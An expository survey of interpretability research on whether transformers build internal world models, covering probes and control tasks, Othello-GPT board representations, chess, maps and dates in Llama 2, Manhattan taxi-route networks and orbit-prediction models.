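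A probe's accuracy can reflect what the probe learned in training as well as what the model encodes. To separate the two, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 12, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. A probe that does this well must have largely memorized them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. When they probed for parts of speech, small neural networks were much less selective than linear probes, although both kinds were about equally accurate on the real task.

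A different control keeps the real labels but replaces the trained network with an untrained one with random weights. Even a random network passes on some information about its input, so a probe can do fairly well on its activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend this check when the input and the activations differ greatly in size, because a linear probe on the larger one has more weights to fit.

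### Othello-GPT

Board games are convenient for such tests because a short program can compute the true state of the board after any list of moves. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello, which two players play with black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. For example, if B4 is empty, C4 is white and D4 is black, black can play at B4, which turns C4 black.

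The researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello. It has 8 layers and uses vectors of 512 numbers. The main training set contained 20 million games of random legal moves, and they trained another version on about 140,000 games from real matches. Each game was a list of up to 60 tokens such as "C5". The training data did not include the rules, the colours of the discs, or any information that C5 is next to C4 or even that there is a board.

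After training on the random games, the network's most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. There are far too many possible games for memorisation to explain this. Li, Hopkins and colleagues also trained a network on 20 million games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and therefore a quarter of all possible games. This network still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

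They then trained probes to classify every tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer. A probe with one hidden layer, which can compute non-linear functions, misclassified about 1.7% of the tiles at the seventh layer of the trained network. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26.2% on an untrained network. The probe therefore didn't compute the board from the moves by itself, or it would have succeeded on both networks.

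To test whether the network uses the board encoded in its activations, the researchers edited it. In the example above, changing C4 from white to black makes B4 illegal, unless another line of discs also makes it legal. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported the new colour for C4. Editing a single layer was not enough. In one case they show, the next layer restored the original disc, presumably because it could still draw on unedited information from earlier moves. They therefore repeated the edit at every later layer.

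After editing the activations, the researchers compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both missing and extra moves as mistakes. The network averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. For boards that no legal game could reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. This is strong evidence that the network uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves, since it couldn't have seen those boards in training.

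Othello-GPT therefore meets most of the criteria. Its output gives probabilities for moves and does not contain the colours of the discs in any simple form, so the board representation is emergent. The representation is causal because editing it changed the predicted moves. The network also had to learn the colours of the discs, but not which tiles are occupied. A tile is occupied once its token has appeared in the list of moves, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues note is a linear function of the input.

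### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels, not because the network stored the board in a non-linear form. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so a black disc switches between "mine" and "yours" with every move. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of the tiles correctly at its best layer.

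Suppose $s$ is +1 for a disc belonging to the player whose turn it is and −1 for an opponent's disc, and $t$ is +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. A disc is black when the product $st$ is +1. A linear probe can add $s$ and $t$ but can't multiply them, so it can't recover the colour. About half the tiles are empty on average over a game, so a linear probe that identified the empty tiles and chose the colour of the rest at random would be right about 75% of the time, which matches the 75% accuracy of Nanda and colleagues' linear probe for black and white.

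The researchers could now edit a tile by adding one vector to the residual stream, instead of adjusting the activations in many steps. Changing a disc's owner this way led to 0.10 mistakes per position, about the same as the older method. They could also erase a disc by adding the direction for "empty", which led to 0.02 mistakes per position. As with the circle of weekdays, whether a representation counted as linear depended on which features the researchers looked for.

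They also found signs of how the network computes the board. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. Another set of directions marks the discs flipped by the latest move. Editing these directions changed the predicted moves as expected, though less reliably. The edit left 0.486 mistakes per position, compared with 1.686 without it. The flipped discs are the difference between one board and the next, so this is some evidence that the network represents changes to the board as well as its current state.

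Othello-GPT can't replay a game one move at a time. Each update would depend on the one before, so a 60-move game would take 60 layers, and the network has 8. It has to compute the current board from the whole list of moves in a few large steps, unlike a person, who follows the game move by move.

### Chess, and seven other models

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Adam Karvonen (2024) did similar experiments on chess. He trained a transformer to predict the next character in written records of real games. Linear probes could read the positions of the pieces from the model's activations, and editing this internal board changed the model's moves accordingly. The model meets roughly the same criteria as Othello-GPT, but in a harder game and with moves that people chose deliberately.

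Karvonen also found that the network estimates how skilled the players are, which helps it predict their next moves, since strong players and beginners often choose different moves in the same position. When he added a vector for high skill to the network's activations, it won up to 2.6 times as often. A record of moves doesn't include the players' skill, so the network had inferred something about the process that produced the text.

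In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When asked for two moves in a row, the models made errors 2.8% to 6.2% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary language often made them worse at Othello.

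This shows that many kinds of transformer can learn to make legal moves, but the evidence about their internal boards is weaker. For pairs of models, Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's, then measured how similar the vectors were after mapping. The similarity ranged from 69% to 97%. They did not train probes or edit activations. The abstract reports up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", but these scores compare models with each other, not with the true board. Two models could resemble each other just because both track which tiles have been played, which is a simple function of the input.

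The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games. On the random games, models with that much training chose an illegal move between 27% and 38% of the time, so they probably didn't have an accurate representation of the board in common. The probes and edits remain better evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board, though Yuan and Søgaard consider their own results stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies. Their results are more like a useful check that Othello-GPT's success at making legal moves was not peculiar to one architecture.

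### A world model or many local rules?

Some researchers instead think Othello-GPT applies a large collection of local rules. In *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, Lin and colleagues (2024) found neurons that seem to follow such rules. One neuron in an early layer follows roughly this rule: if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. As stated, the rule doesn't depend on the colours of the discs, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other neurons have to correct it.

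In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict each neuron's activation from the state of the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for each of 913 neurons, out of 2,048. A typical rule is that one tile is empty, the next one on the diagonal is the opponent's, and the one after that is the current player's, which makes a move at the empty tile legal.

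These rules also affect the network's output. When Singh and colleagues replaced the rule-like neurons with their decision trees, the network still mostly predicted legal moves, whereas removing those neurons made it much worse. They also switched off only the neurons for one pattern, such as a particular diagonal, that makes a move legal. On the 48 tiles away from the centre, the move's probability fell to less than a tenth of its former value in 34% of the positions where that pattern made it legal, but in only 8% of the positions where a different pattern did. The neurons are therefore fairly specific, but the network must also have other ways to predict the same move, because otherwise the drop would have happened more often.

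It isn't obvious that any of this counts against a world model. Legality in Othello depends on local patterns, since a move is legal when a straight line runs from an empty tile through one or more of the opponent's discs to one of the player's own. Counting every starting tile, direction and length, there are 960 such patterns, and one layer of Othello-GPT has more than twice as many neurons. A programmer with a perfect picture of the board would still have to check these patterns, as the rule-like neurons in layers 5 and 6 do. Their rules also refer to whether tiles are empty or hold the player's or the opponent's discs, and according to Singh and colleagues, the earlier layers build up this information. The rules in the later layers therefore depend on the representation of the board, which is why the edits work.

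A more serious objection is that the network may sometimes predict moves without first working out the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which all 64 tiles were correct with the layer at which the legal moves were correct. From about the middle of the game, the network often had the right moves before it had the right board, contrary to what they expected, and this became more common towards the end. When few tiles are empty, most of them may be legal moves, so a simpler rule will often work. But editing the board still changed the predicted moves in late positions, with only 0.112 mistakes on average, so the network probably uses several methods at once.

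The early layers also use local rules to construct the board. These rules don't rule out a world model under the definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, which requires the right representation but not any particular way of computing it. They may greatly affect reliability, however, because rules that fit the training games could fail together in an unusual position, leaving the network to predict moves from a wrong board. Singh and colleagues also mention work from 2025 that found more general circuits for passing changes of ownership from one move to the next, so the network doesn't rely only on local rules. On balance, the evidence supports an internal board that the network uses much of the time, alongside shortcuts that explain some of its predictions without the board.

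### Maps, dates and object positions

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games, so its world is a 64-tile board. Models trained on ordinary text are harder to study because nobody can write down the full state of the world that a web page describes. Researchers therefore choose a small part of that world that they can check.

The best-known example is Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave the names of tens of thousands of places to Meta's Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. With the largest model, at 70 billion weights, the probes explained about 91% of the variation in the locations of places around the world. They also trained probes to predict dates for historical figures, works of art and news headlines, with considerable success.

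This satisfies the correspondence requirement, since places far apart in the world are also far apart along the directions the probes found. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubt that it satisfies their condition of being learned. Older methods that count which words occur near each other and apply a linear transformation to the counts already yield rough models of many things, including geography. Texts mention Lyon with Grenoble more often than with Osaka, so a map could be a by-product of these counts.

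The objection is reasonable, although it stretches their definition a little. The input to Llama 2 was only the name of a place, which contains no latitude, so the network must have stored something about where the place is. But it may have done so just by learning which names occur together. Latitude and longitude may also be attributes that the model retrieves at the end of a name, like the year a museum opened. The coordinates could then be accurate for every city without the model using them as a map.

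To show that a model uses its map of cities, researchers would have to change a city's location in the activations and check whether the model's answers about distances, routes and neighbouring countries changed to match. Even a map that passed this test would be static. It would represent where Paris and Berlin are, but not what happens when someone drives from one to the other, so it is only part of a world model in the fuller sense, which includes how states change. A network trained on Manhattan taxi rides makes revealing errors about such changes.

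Tehenan and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied positions that a model can't have stored in its weights. They wrote artificial descriptions of object positions, trained probes to read the positions from the activations, and checked whether the positions fitted together into a consistent space. They also edited the activations and report that the model uses these representations. This evidence meets more of the criteria than the map of cities does, because the arrangements are new and they tested whether the model uses the representations.

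The difficult condition is again that the world model be learned. If a sentence states that the lamp is to the left of the vase, a probe might only need to detect the word "left". A better test would use positions that follow from several sentences together but are stated in none of them. These descriptions are also static, like the map of cities.

### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

A world model should also separate what could happen from what couldn't. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) tested whether language models make this distinction, using sentences about four kinds of events. For example, cooling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday nonsensical.

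To find a direction for the difference between two kinds, say improbable and impossible, they ran many pairs of sentences through a model and saved the activation vectors at the final full stop. They subtracted one vector from the other in each pair and averaged the results:

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(r_i^{+} - r_i^{-}\right)$$

For a new pair, they took the dot product of each sentence's vector with $\bar{v}$ and checked whether the correct sentence had the higher value. Guessing would be right half the time. According to Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* (2026), the correct sentence had the higher value about 85% of the time even for the most similar kinds of events, such as improbable and impossible ones.

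The new pairs came from other datasets and differed from the ones that defined the directions. For instance, most of the impossible events in the original pairs broke laws of physics, while the new pairs included biological impossibilities such as being born with two wings. The directions worked well only in models with at least 2 billion weights. Finer distinctions appeared in larger models, in later layers and after longer training. Models separated nonsense from everything else first, and improbable events from impossible ones last.

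*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) showed that the probability a model gives a sentence is an unreliable guide to whether the event it describes is possible. Several models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, gave a higher probability to a sentence in which a brake gives a car a parking ticket than to one in which an explorer does. Under some conditions, all the models tested did worse than chance. The association between "brake" and "car" evidently outweighed the fact that brakes can't write tickets.

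Lepori and colleagues included pairs like this one, and their directions still worked where sentence probabilities were misleading. The directions also worked on pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". These contain the same words, so a probe that only added up a score for each word, regardless of position, would give both sentences the same total. This is useful evidence that the models have learned the distinction, although the researchers did not compare the trained models with untrained ones.

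The directions also matched people's uncertainty. Lepori and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to survey answers to predict, from a sentence's position along the directions, how many people would call the event possible. The predictions below are for sentences left out of the fitting, and use activations from Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights.

| Someone is about to… | People who called it possible | Prediction from the directions | Prediction from sentence probability |
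|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The evidence that models use these directions is weaker. Lepori and colleagues added them to the activations of two small models while the models completed sentences, and they call the results preliminary. When pushed towards the impossible, one model continued "Someone fed the child with a" with "new song" and "video game", which fits the intended effect. The other continued "Someone treated the wound using a" with "Japanese" and "French", which looks more like damage to the model's output than like an impossible event. On average, the unedited model assigned lower probability to continuations produced by a push towards the impossible than to those produced by a push towards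 the improbable, and lower still to those produced by a push towards nonsense. But the researchers compared these edits only with no edit, and a random push of the same strength might also have made the text stranger.

The results of Michaelov and colleagues are a reason for caution here too. If the activations distinguish an explorer from a brake but the next-word probabilities favour the brake, the model doesn't fully use the distinction in that sentence, so the condition of use is only partly met.

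Representing that an event is impossible is also different from modeling why. A direction in a model's activations that separates cooling a drink with snow from cooling it with fire doesn't represent heat, temperature or any other reason that fire can't cool a drink. The model might distinguish the two by simulating the events in some way, or it might have learned which tools people mention with which tasks. To find out more, Lepori and colleagues propose writing sentences that break different laws of physics and seeing which ones the models' activations mark as impossible.

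## Why a model with an accurate internal map can still fail

The experiments on Othello-GPT give good reason to think that a network trained only to predict moves can build an internal board and use it. How dependable such representations are is a separate question, and the most thorough work on it examines a network trained on taxi directions in Manhattan. In 2024, one group concluded from the network's mistakes that it had no coherent map of the streets. In September 2026, another group looked inside the same network, found a very accurate map, and traced the mistakes to a different cause.

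### Taxi routes without a map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built training data from public records of taxi pickups and dropoffs. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, and wrote each ride as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "north, northwest, east". The data contained no coordinates, street names or indication of where two routes cross.

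The researchers trained separate GPT-2-style transformers on three kinds of routes between the same sorts of places: the shortest routes, the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths that imitate traffic, and random walks, which wander before reaching the destination.

All three networks did well on pairs of places not in their training data. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were legal, meaning every move followed a real street. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. A linear probe identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time. By the usual standards for board games, all three networks had recovered the map.

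### Why legal moves prove little

Vafa and colleagues use a version of the game Connect-4 to show what is wrong with those standards. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns until it is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. Suppose the grid is 1,000 rows high. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the game, will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions. If we judged the program only by its next moves, we would conclude that it had recovered the board almost perfectly, even though it doesn't represent the board at all.

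Very different positions can allow the same next move, so telling them apart requires looking further ahead. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, guarantees that this works in any world with a finite number of states where each move from a given state leads to exactly one next state. If two states differ in what can ever follow from them, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other.

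Write $L(q)$ for all the sequences of moves that are legal from state $q$. The sequences that first reveal the difference between two states form what Vafa and colleagues call the boundary:

$$B(q_1,q_2)=\{a_1\dots a_k \in L(q_1)\setminus L(q_2) \;:\; a_1\dots a_j \in L(q_2) \text{ for all } j<k\}$$

Suppose a taxi can go north or east from either of two intersections, and north again after going north. Only from the first intersection can it then turn east. The sequence "north, north, east" is on the boundary, while "north" and "north, north" don't distinguish the two places. (In the taxi data, a state also includes the destination, because a ride may only end there. This makes about 21 million states.)

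Vafa and colleagues derived two tests from this. The compression test takes two routes that have reached the same intersection and are headed for the same destination. The network generates 30 continuations after one route, and the pair fails if the network gives any token in them a probability of 1% or less after the other route. Compression here means grouping, since the network should treat many different routes as one place.

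The distinction test compares two routes that lead to different states. The true boundary between those states consists of sequences that are valid after the first route but not the second. Recall is the share of these sequences that the network accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the network's own distinctions that are real. The random Connect-4 program would have a recall of zero because it accepts every sequence after either route.

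| Training routes | Legal next moves | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures for legal moves are rounded. On the other tests, a perfect map would score 1. The network trained on random walks distinguished different places almost perfectly, but it failed the compression test, which checks whether a model treats two routes to the same place alike, half the time. It passed that test every time when the researchers looked only one move ahead.

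### Flyovers and detours

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They had the network generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and followed each route on the real map. When the network made a move where no street existed, they added a street to whichever nearby intersection best fit the later moves. The resulting map looked little like Manhattan. Some streets labelled northwest ran east, and others would have needed flyovers to cross other streets.

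A few random slips could not have produced this. When the researchers took correct routes and altered them at random, as often as the network made errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". (People's mental maps of cities contain errors too, so a faulty map is not the same as no map.)

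They then forced the networks to take detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen move with a random legal one. When each move had a 1% chance of being replaced, the share of legal routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 8%. The random-walk network's share barely fell until the chance reached 75%, when 74% of its routes were still legal. That fell to 51% when the replacements were the legal moves to which the network gave the lowest probability, instead of random ones.

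Two versions of Othello-GPT had opposite results on the same tests. The version trained on random moves scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both measures of distinction. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and 0.65 and 0.27 on the measures of distinction. Both versions played perfectly legal games without interference. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the first version still played 97% of its games without an illegal move, but the second did so in only 5%.

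Random data may help because they cover situations that sensible drivers and strong players avoid. A shortest route contains no wrong turns, so a network trained on such routes gets no examples of recovering from one. In Othello, the amount of data could also explain the difference, since the random set was more than 100 times larger. Data volume is a weaker explanation for Manhattan, where the network trained on routes with traffic did far worse than the random-walk network despite processing more tokens (about 8.4 billion versus 4.7 billion, counting repeated passes).

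Vafa and colleagues also tested eight large language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, its judgments about which further clues were allowed agreed only 21% of the time. These models are several generations old, so the result is mainly useful as another example of a model answering well without making consistent judgments.

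### The map inside the network

All of this evidence comes from the routes the networks produced. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) instead examined the activations of the random-walk network, which they call TaxiGPT. TaxiGPT has 48 layers, 1.5 billion weights and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers per token.

For each intersection $v$, they averaged the activation vectors from many visits to it, then subtracted the average over all intersections:

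$$u_v = c_v - \bar{c}$$

The result, $u_v$, is a direction for that intersection. During a new ride, the intersection whose average was closest to the current activation served as the estimate of the taxi's position. At layer 18, this method was correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections.

They then edited the position. Suppose a taxi is at intersection X, one move west of its goal, so the right move is east. Another intersection, T, is one move south of the goal, so from there the right move is north. The researchers subtracted the direction for X from the activation at layer 11 and added the direction for T:

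$$h \leftarrow h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

If the network now chooses north, the edit has worked. The test covered 24,877 scenes and 4,202 intersections. For 94.0% of the intersections, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes. In a sample of 200 scenes, it worked 93% of the time. Adding and subtracting the directions of random intersections instead worked 8% of the time.

A map must represent which street leads where, as well as the places themselves. The researchers trained one linear probe for each of the eight compass directions to predict the next intersection from the network's current activations. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections they had not been trained on, including for moves the taxi did not take. In another test, the researchers inserted the activation direction for an intersection and then gave the network a move. In 76.6% of 8,934 cases, the activation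 direction that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection.

Beckmann and colleagues argue that this meets the conditions of correspondence and exploitation described earlier. The position edit alone would not be enough for the stricter version, because a network with a fixed response to each intersection would also pass that test. The way the network tracks the taxi is better evidence. When the researchers erased position information from the activations of earlier tokens, they could identify the current intersection only 14.8% of the time, down from 99.8%. Keeping just the six most recent positions restored this to 91.7%. The network therefore seems to compute the taxi's position from its recent positions and its moves since then, which requires the connections between places.

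The network needs more than information about which moves are legal to get a taxi to its destination. It also encodes the bearing from the taxi to its goal in what the researchers call a goal compass, two directions in the activations that together form a circle. When the researchers set the compass to a bearing of their choice, the taxi travelled that way for the next 12 moves, with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, more than 99% of the moves remained legal, but the network reached goals 18 to 32 moves away only 23% of the time, down from 94%.

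### How the network loses its place

The random-walk network has directions for more than 4,500 intersections, mostly within 244 dimensions, so the directions overlap and interfere with each other, as in any superposition. On average, each direction's nearest neighbor is only 48 degrees away, or a dot product of about 0.67 for unit vectors.

Suppose the network represents the current intersection with a strength of 360, a typical value in the milder cases of confusion. The reading for that intersection is then 360, and the reading for a close neighbour in the network's representation space is about 241. If the strength falls to 171, the readings fall to 171 and about 115, which are only about 56 apart. Other activity typically shifts each reading up or down by about 50, so it can easily put the wrong intersection ahead. The network then favours moves that are legal at the wrong intersection,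 and one of them may be illegal where the taxi is.

Many of these mix-ups are harmless. Intersections with the same set of legal moves tend to have similar directions, an arrangement that Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. If the network confuses two corners that both allow only north and east, its next move is still legal, and it can recover its position from the activations at earlier tokens. Overlap helps here because the most likely mistakes do the least harm, whereas in earlier toy networks it helped because features that occurred together reinforced each other's readings.

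The position signal weakens in situations that the training data hardly covered. The median starting distance from the goal was 9 moves in the training rides and 32 in the rides used to reconstruct the map. Some of the latter were still at least 20 moves from the goal after 60 or more moves. Such positions made up 0.1% of a sample like the training data and 5.4% of the test rides, but accounted for 57% of the rides that ended in an illegal move.

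In these tests, 8.5% of rides included an illegal move. In about a quarter of these cases, a wrong intersection with an overlapping direction had the highest reading. In just under a quarter, the right intersection had the highest reading, but weaker signals from wrong ones still affected the choice of move. In 29%, the strongest wrong intersection hardly overlapped with the right one, which looks more like a general breakdown of the position signal than confusion between similar directions. Another 16% occurred late in long rides, when a feature that promotes stopping had become active. Interference is therefore the main explanation for only about half of the illegal moves, although removing stray activity from the position signal made illegal moves less likely in all four groups.

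To confirm that the map was sound, the researchers added the correct intersection's direction after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. When detours replaced three quarters of the moves with the least likely legal ones, the share of rides that ended at the goal rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The edit helps diagnose failures more than fix them, because the researchers had to know the taxi's position and supply it to the network. About three quarters of the failures on detours remained, so a lost position does not explain them, at least as far as this edit can correct one.

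The compression test measured something other than what its designers intended. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 failed the test. In every pair, the network's activations identified the same, correct intersection after both routes. The failures came later, when the continuations reached unfamiliar situations. The researchers then kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and moved only the destination. The score was 0.98 when the destination was up to 4 moves away and 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away. A continuation to a distant destination can be up to about 85 moves long, so 30 continuations can contain roughly 2,500 chances to fail.

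The reconstructed map has a similar problem, because the method assumed that each illegal move revealed a false street. A network that has lost track of its location will produce illegal moves even if every street in its map is correct. Such errors may also explain why random alterations did less damage to the map. A network that has confused two intersections can make several moves in a row that fit the wrong part of the city, while a random alteration changes only one move.

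### Where the original criticism stands

Beckmann and colleagues also measured the two networks trained on shortest routes, and found much weaker maps.

| | Shortest routes | Shortest, with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where most position edits worked | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection predicted correctly | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
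| Intersections with exactly the right legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Error when steering by the compass | 26° | 23° | 18° |
| Rides that reached the goal despite detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

Part of the gap in the first row comes from the method. For the network trained on shortest routes, a trained probe identified the current intersection 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the averaged directions. But edits along the probe's directions worked less often than edits along the averaged ones, and the other rows support the same conclusion. Vafa and colleagues were therefore right about these two networks, and right that a network can find excellent routes without a good map, but they were wrong to extend their conclusion to the random-walk network.

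That mistake is easy to make if we ask only whether a network has a world model. Having an internal map, locating a position on it and using it to reach a goal are separate abilities, and each can fail while the others work. The random-walk network represents the streets accurately but sometimes fails to locate the taxi on them. Without its compass, the same network still makes legal moves, so it must be keeping track of the taxi fairly well, but it can't use the map to reach a distant goal. The networks trained on shortest routes have a working compass but little of a map.

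A network's map and its ability to track the taxi's position can also improve separately. Two smaller networks trained on random walks had maps about as good as the large one's but lost the taxi's position less often, in 0.56% and 0.24% of moves, compared with 1.52% for the large network. Both had gone through the training data six times instead of once, which may explain some of the difference. During training, a network of this smaller size learned which moves were legal long before it could tell the intersections apart, so a test of legal moves would have missed most of what it had yet to learn. After 1,500 of 300,000 training steps, it had exactly the right set of legal moves for 87% of intersections, but the researchers could reliably identify only 9% of intersections from its activations.

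### From orbits to forces

All of these tests measure how well a network does what it was trained to do, in easier or harder conditions. People usually expect more from a model of the world. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling objects and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits had learned anything like Newton's law.

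Their method, the inductive bias probe, looks at how a network generalises from a few examples of a new task. Many rules fit any small set of examples, so a learner's choice among them reflects what it already treats as similar. In the simplest version, the researchers give each state of the world a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network further on 100 labelled examples. They do this 100 times with different labels and compare the predictions for pairs of new inputs. If $\phi(x)$ is the true state behind input $x$ and $\hat{m}(x)$ is the network's prediction, the two scores are

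$$R = \Pr\big(\hat{m}(x)=\hat{m}(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$D = 1-\Pr\big(\hat{m}(x)=\hat{m}(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

before rescaling so that 0 means no useful information and 1 is perfect. $R$ is high if the network treats two histories that lead to the same state alike, and $D$ is high if it treats different states differently.

For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions extremely well, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Slow planets are easy to predict, but the network's squared error was also about 6,000 times smaller than that of simply guessing that a planet stays where it was. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

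$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. The network's predictions for our own solar system were poor, even with 1% of the true forces as training examples.

In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. For five different samples of the network's predictions, it found five different formulas, including these two:

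$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)), \qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \tfrac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

These formulas aren't necessarily laws that the network had learned, because a search program will produce something strange when it has to fit predictions that follow no simple rule. When the researchers gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities along with the same examples, the search program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions all five times, so the network's poor predictions were not due to a shortage of information.

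One objection is that an orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass, since light and heavy planets can follow the same path around a sun. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training examples. The masses within a system don't change, so the network only had to work out how the force varies with distance. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search program again failed to find Newton's law.

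They ran a small version of this test on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data presumably included Newton's law many times. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the remaining forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so the models may have learned the law but failed to recognize that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025.

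### Did the network have a reason to learn forces?

An ellipse is a short and accurate description of an orbit, and a network that predicts positions by continuing an ellipse doesn't need to calculate forces. So even if compression favours finding the process behind the data, Kepler's description may already be short enough for a single planet orbiting a sun.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for causes in how Vafa and colleagues had set up the task. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and treated every bin as a separate token rather than as an ordinary number. Neighbouring bins therefore began training with unrelated embedding vectors, and the network had to learn from the orbits that they were next to each other.

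It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues fitted a line to predict each bin's coordinate from its embedding vector, the $R^2$ was about 0.86. Plotted in this way, a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. The force depends on the distance between planet and sun, which is hard to calculate from such a blurred map. (Later layers might still recover the positions in some non-linear way, so the poor embeddings are a likely cause of the failure rather than a proven one.)

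In smaller experiments with simple oscillations, they measured how the map depends on the number of training tokens $D$ and the number of bins $V$:

$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Replacing the bins with ordinary numbers avoids this problem, but small errors then build up as the network feeds its own predictions back in. Adding noise to the positions in the training data made the network much more robust to these errors.

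With these changes, what the network learned depended on how much of the orbit it could use. Given a long stretch of past positions, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve. When Liu and colleagues limited it to the most recent positions, they found representations of Newtonian force in its activations. This makes sense because, over short intervals, the last two positions are enough to calculate the next one from Newton's law but too few to fit an ellipse.

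The result weakens any general claim that transformers can't learn mechanics from orbits. But the researchers knew Newton's law and chose a set-up that favoured it, so the result doesn't show that transformers would learn mechanics unaided. All the simulated planets also orbited a central body of the same mass, which makes the law easier to find.

### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied the inductive bias probe to Othello. A transformer that made legal moves 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning the game had not made the network organise new tasks around the board.

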